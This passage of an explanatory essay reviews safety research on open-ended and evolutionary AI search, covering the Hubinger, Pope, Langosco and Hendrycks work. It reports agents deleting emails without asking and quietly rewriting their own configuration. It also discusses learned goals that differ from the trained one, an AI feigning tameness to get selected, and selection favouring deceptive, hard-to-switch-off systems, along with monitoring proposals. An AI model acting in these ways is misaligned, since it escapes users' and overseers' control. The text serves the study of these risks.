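Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence in biology. People released cane toads in Australia to control pests, but the toads failed to control them and caused great ecological damage. But breeders turned wolves into dogs, and needed only 30 generations to produce tame foxes. These examples suggest that selecting directly for a visible trait is more reliable than intervening in a whole ecosystem.

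They propose measuring how controllable open-ended searches are while the stakes are still low.

- Run a search for a while, then continue it several times with different seeds to see how far the results diverge.
- Try to fill chosen cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever producing a high-scoring candidate in forbidden ones.
- Train POET's walking robots in one simulation, then test them in another with different physics.

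The second experiment is important because testing a dangerous candidate can itself cause harm. For example, a controller can break the robot during a test, before the search rejects that controller.

Hughes and colleagues argue that safety is also necessary for a system to be useful. People can't guide a system if they don't understand what it produces, and once they can no longer learn from it, it isn't open-ended for them. They suggest building systems that teach their users and alert them to important surprises. They also propose limiting risky exploration and side effects, and making sure governments can change rules quickly. They warn that several safe parts may form an unsafe whole, which is a reason to test the complete system.

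Developers have an incentive to keep people informed, because a system is more useful when people understand it. That incentive provides no protection by itself, since a system can keep running and acting after people have stopped understanding it.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) add that any safety approval can go out of date. They cite reports about OpenClaw, a software agent that works in people's accounts. One agent deleted emails after a routine that shortens its memory dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent came from an evolutionary search, but both incidents show how a system can change after its developers have tested it.

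Sheth and colleagues consider unpredictability inherent in open-ended systems, because the definition of open-endedness requires novelty. This is a good reason to reassess such a system after it is first approved. But the definition also requires learnability, so people who keep studying the system should get better at predicting what it will do.

Sheth and colleagues want monitors that need little compute to screen everything the system produces and send suspicious cases to better monitors or to people. Developers would repeat safety tests as the system changed, limit how much more complex each new product could be, and keep the search close to behaviours they know are safe. The last restriction would have a serious drawback, since it could rule out distant stepping stones. They also suggest overseers that evolve along with the system, though these would still need a fixed outside test.

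They claim that speed, novelty and safety necessarily conflict, so improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and the quantum work seems to be a counterexample. There, automatic verification let teams reuse one another's programs without reading them first, which made the work faster and more reliable. The conflict is more plausible where nobody can write a specification and people have to judge each result.

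### Does a selected system want what it was selected for?

A search can select candidates for what they do, but different aims can lead to the same behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the danger that a search or training process may produce a system that plans towards a goal of its own. That goal can differ from the one the designers rewarded, as long as pursuing it also led to high scores.

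The main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. It gave people desires that usually had that effect, such as hunger and sexual desire, rather than a general desire to spread their genes. In modern conditions, hunger can lead to obesity, and people use contraception to have sex without having children.

Ecoffet and colleagues see a hopeful side to this. People can question their desires and pursue love, justice or knowledge, even when doing so doesn't give them more descendants. An AI might similarly overcome the crude incentives of the search that produced it.

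This is reassuring only if the AI's new aims are good for us. We approve of how human aims diverged from reproduction because we judge the result by human values. Ecoffet and colleagues note that rational agents might converge on the same values if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, but philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist. Even if they do, an agent could recognise them without caring about them.

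### Is evolution a good analogy for AI training?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection shaped adults' values only indirectly, through the genes that build a brain. That brain then learns for decades, and most of what it learns is lost at death unless people pass it on. AI training directly adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behaviour and keeps those changes.

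Pope also argues that modern people grew up surrounded by sugary food and contraception, so they are more like new systems trained in a different environment than like a finished AI that fails in a new situation.

This makes human evolution weaker evidence about ordinary AI training, but other evidence points to the same danger. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on agents trained by reinforcement learning in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. The experiment shows that gradient-based training can teach the wrong goal, though it doesn't show that the agents had human-like desires.

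How far Pope's reply applies to an evolutionary method depends on what the method changes. Evolution strategies adjust a language model's parameters directly, so the reply applies to them about as well as it does to GRPO. It is less clear how far it applies to self-rewriting agents, because the model stays fixed while the agents' descendants inherit notes and tools, somewhat as people inherit culture. The question is irrelevant to an evolved circle packing, because a packing has no aims.

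The reply is weakest for Clune's AI-generating algorithms, in which each new learner could start from scratch and acquire its own aims. Pope argues that companies don't currently train AI this way, so his argument wouldn't cover a company that did.

Designers of an evolved system would have advantages that natural selection lacked. They could raise the same learner in many environments, observe what it pursued, and select for much more than reproduction. This would eliminate many wrong goals, but it might not eliminate the goal of getting a high score, because a capable learner could understand that its designers were scoring it. Early humans, by contrast, couldn't have aimed for genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

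### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks applies evolutionary reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because companies make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that gain influence against people's interests, for example by deceiving them or becoming hard to switch off. He calls such systems selfish because of their effects, whether or not they have selfish motives.

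Selection can favour selfishness. Suppose ten agents can each share a useful discovery. An agent that shares loses 1 point, and each of the other nine gains half a point. If everyone shares, each agent scores 3.5. If one agent stops sharing, it scores 4.5 and the others score 3. A search that copies the highest-scoring agents will therefore spread the selfish one, until nobody shares and everyone scores zero.

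The result changes if the search compares whole teams, because a team gets 3.5 per agent if its members share and zero if they don't. MAP-Elites also reduces competition, since a candidate competes only for its own cell. Within a single search, the designer can therefore choose rules that reward cooperation. The tame foxes are an encouraging example, although a capable AI might pretend to be tame in order to be selected, which a fox can't do.

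Hendrycks's argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, because no single designer sets the rules of a market. A company that spends months making its agents safer may lose customers to a faster rival. Competition can also reward safety if customers avoid unreliable products or courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, but customers can't avoid a danger they don't notice. Hendrycks therefore recommends regulation and cooperation between developers, so that careful companies don't lose out.
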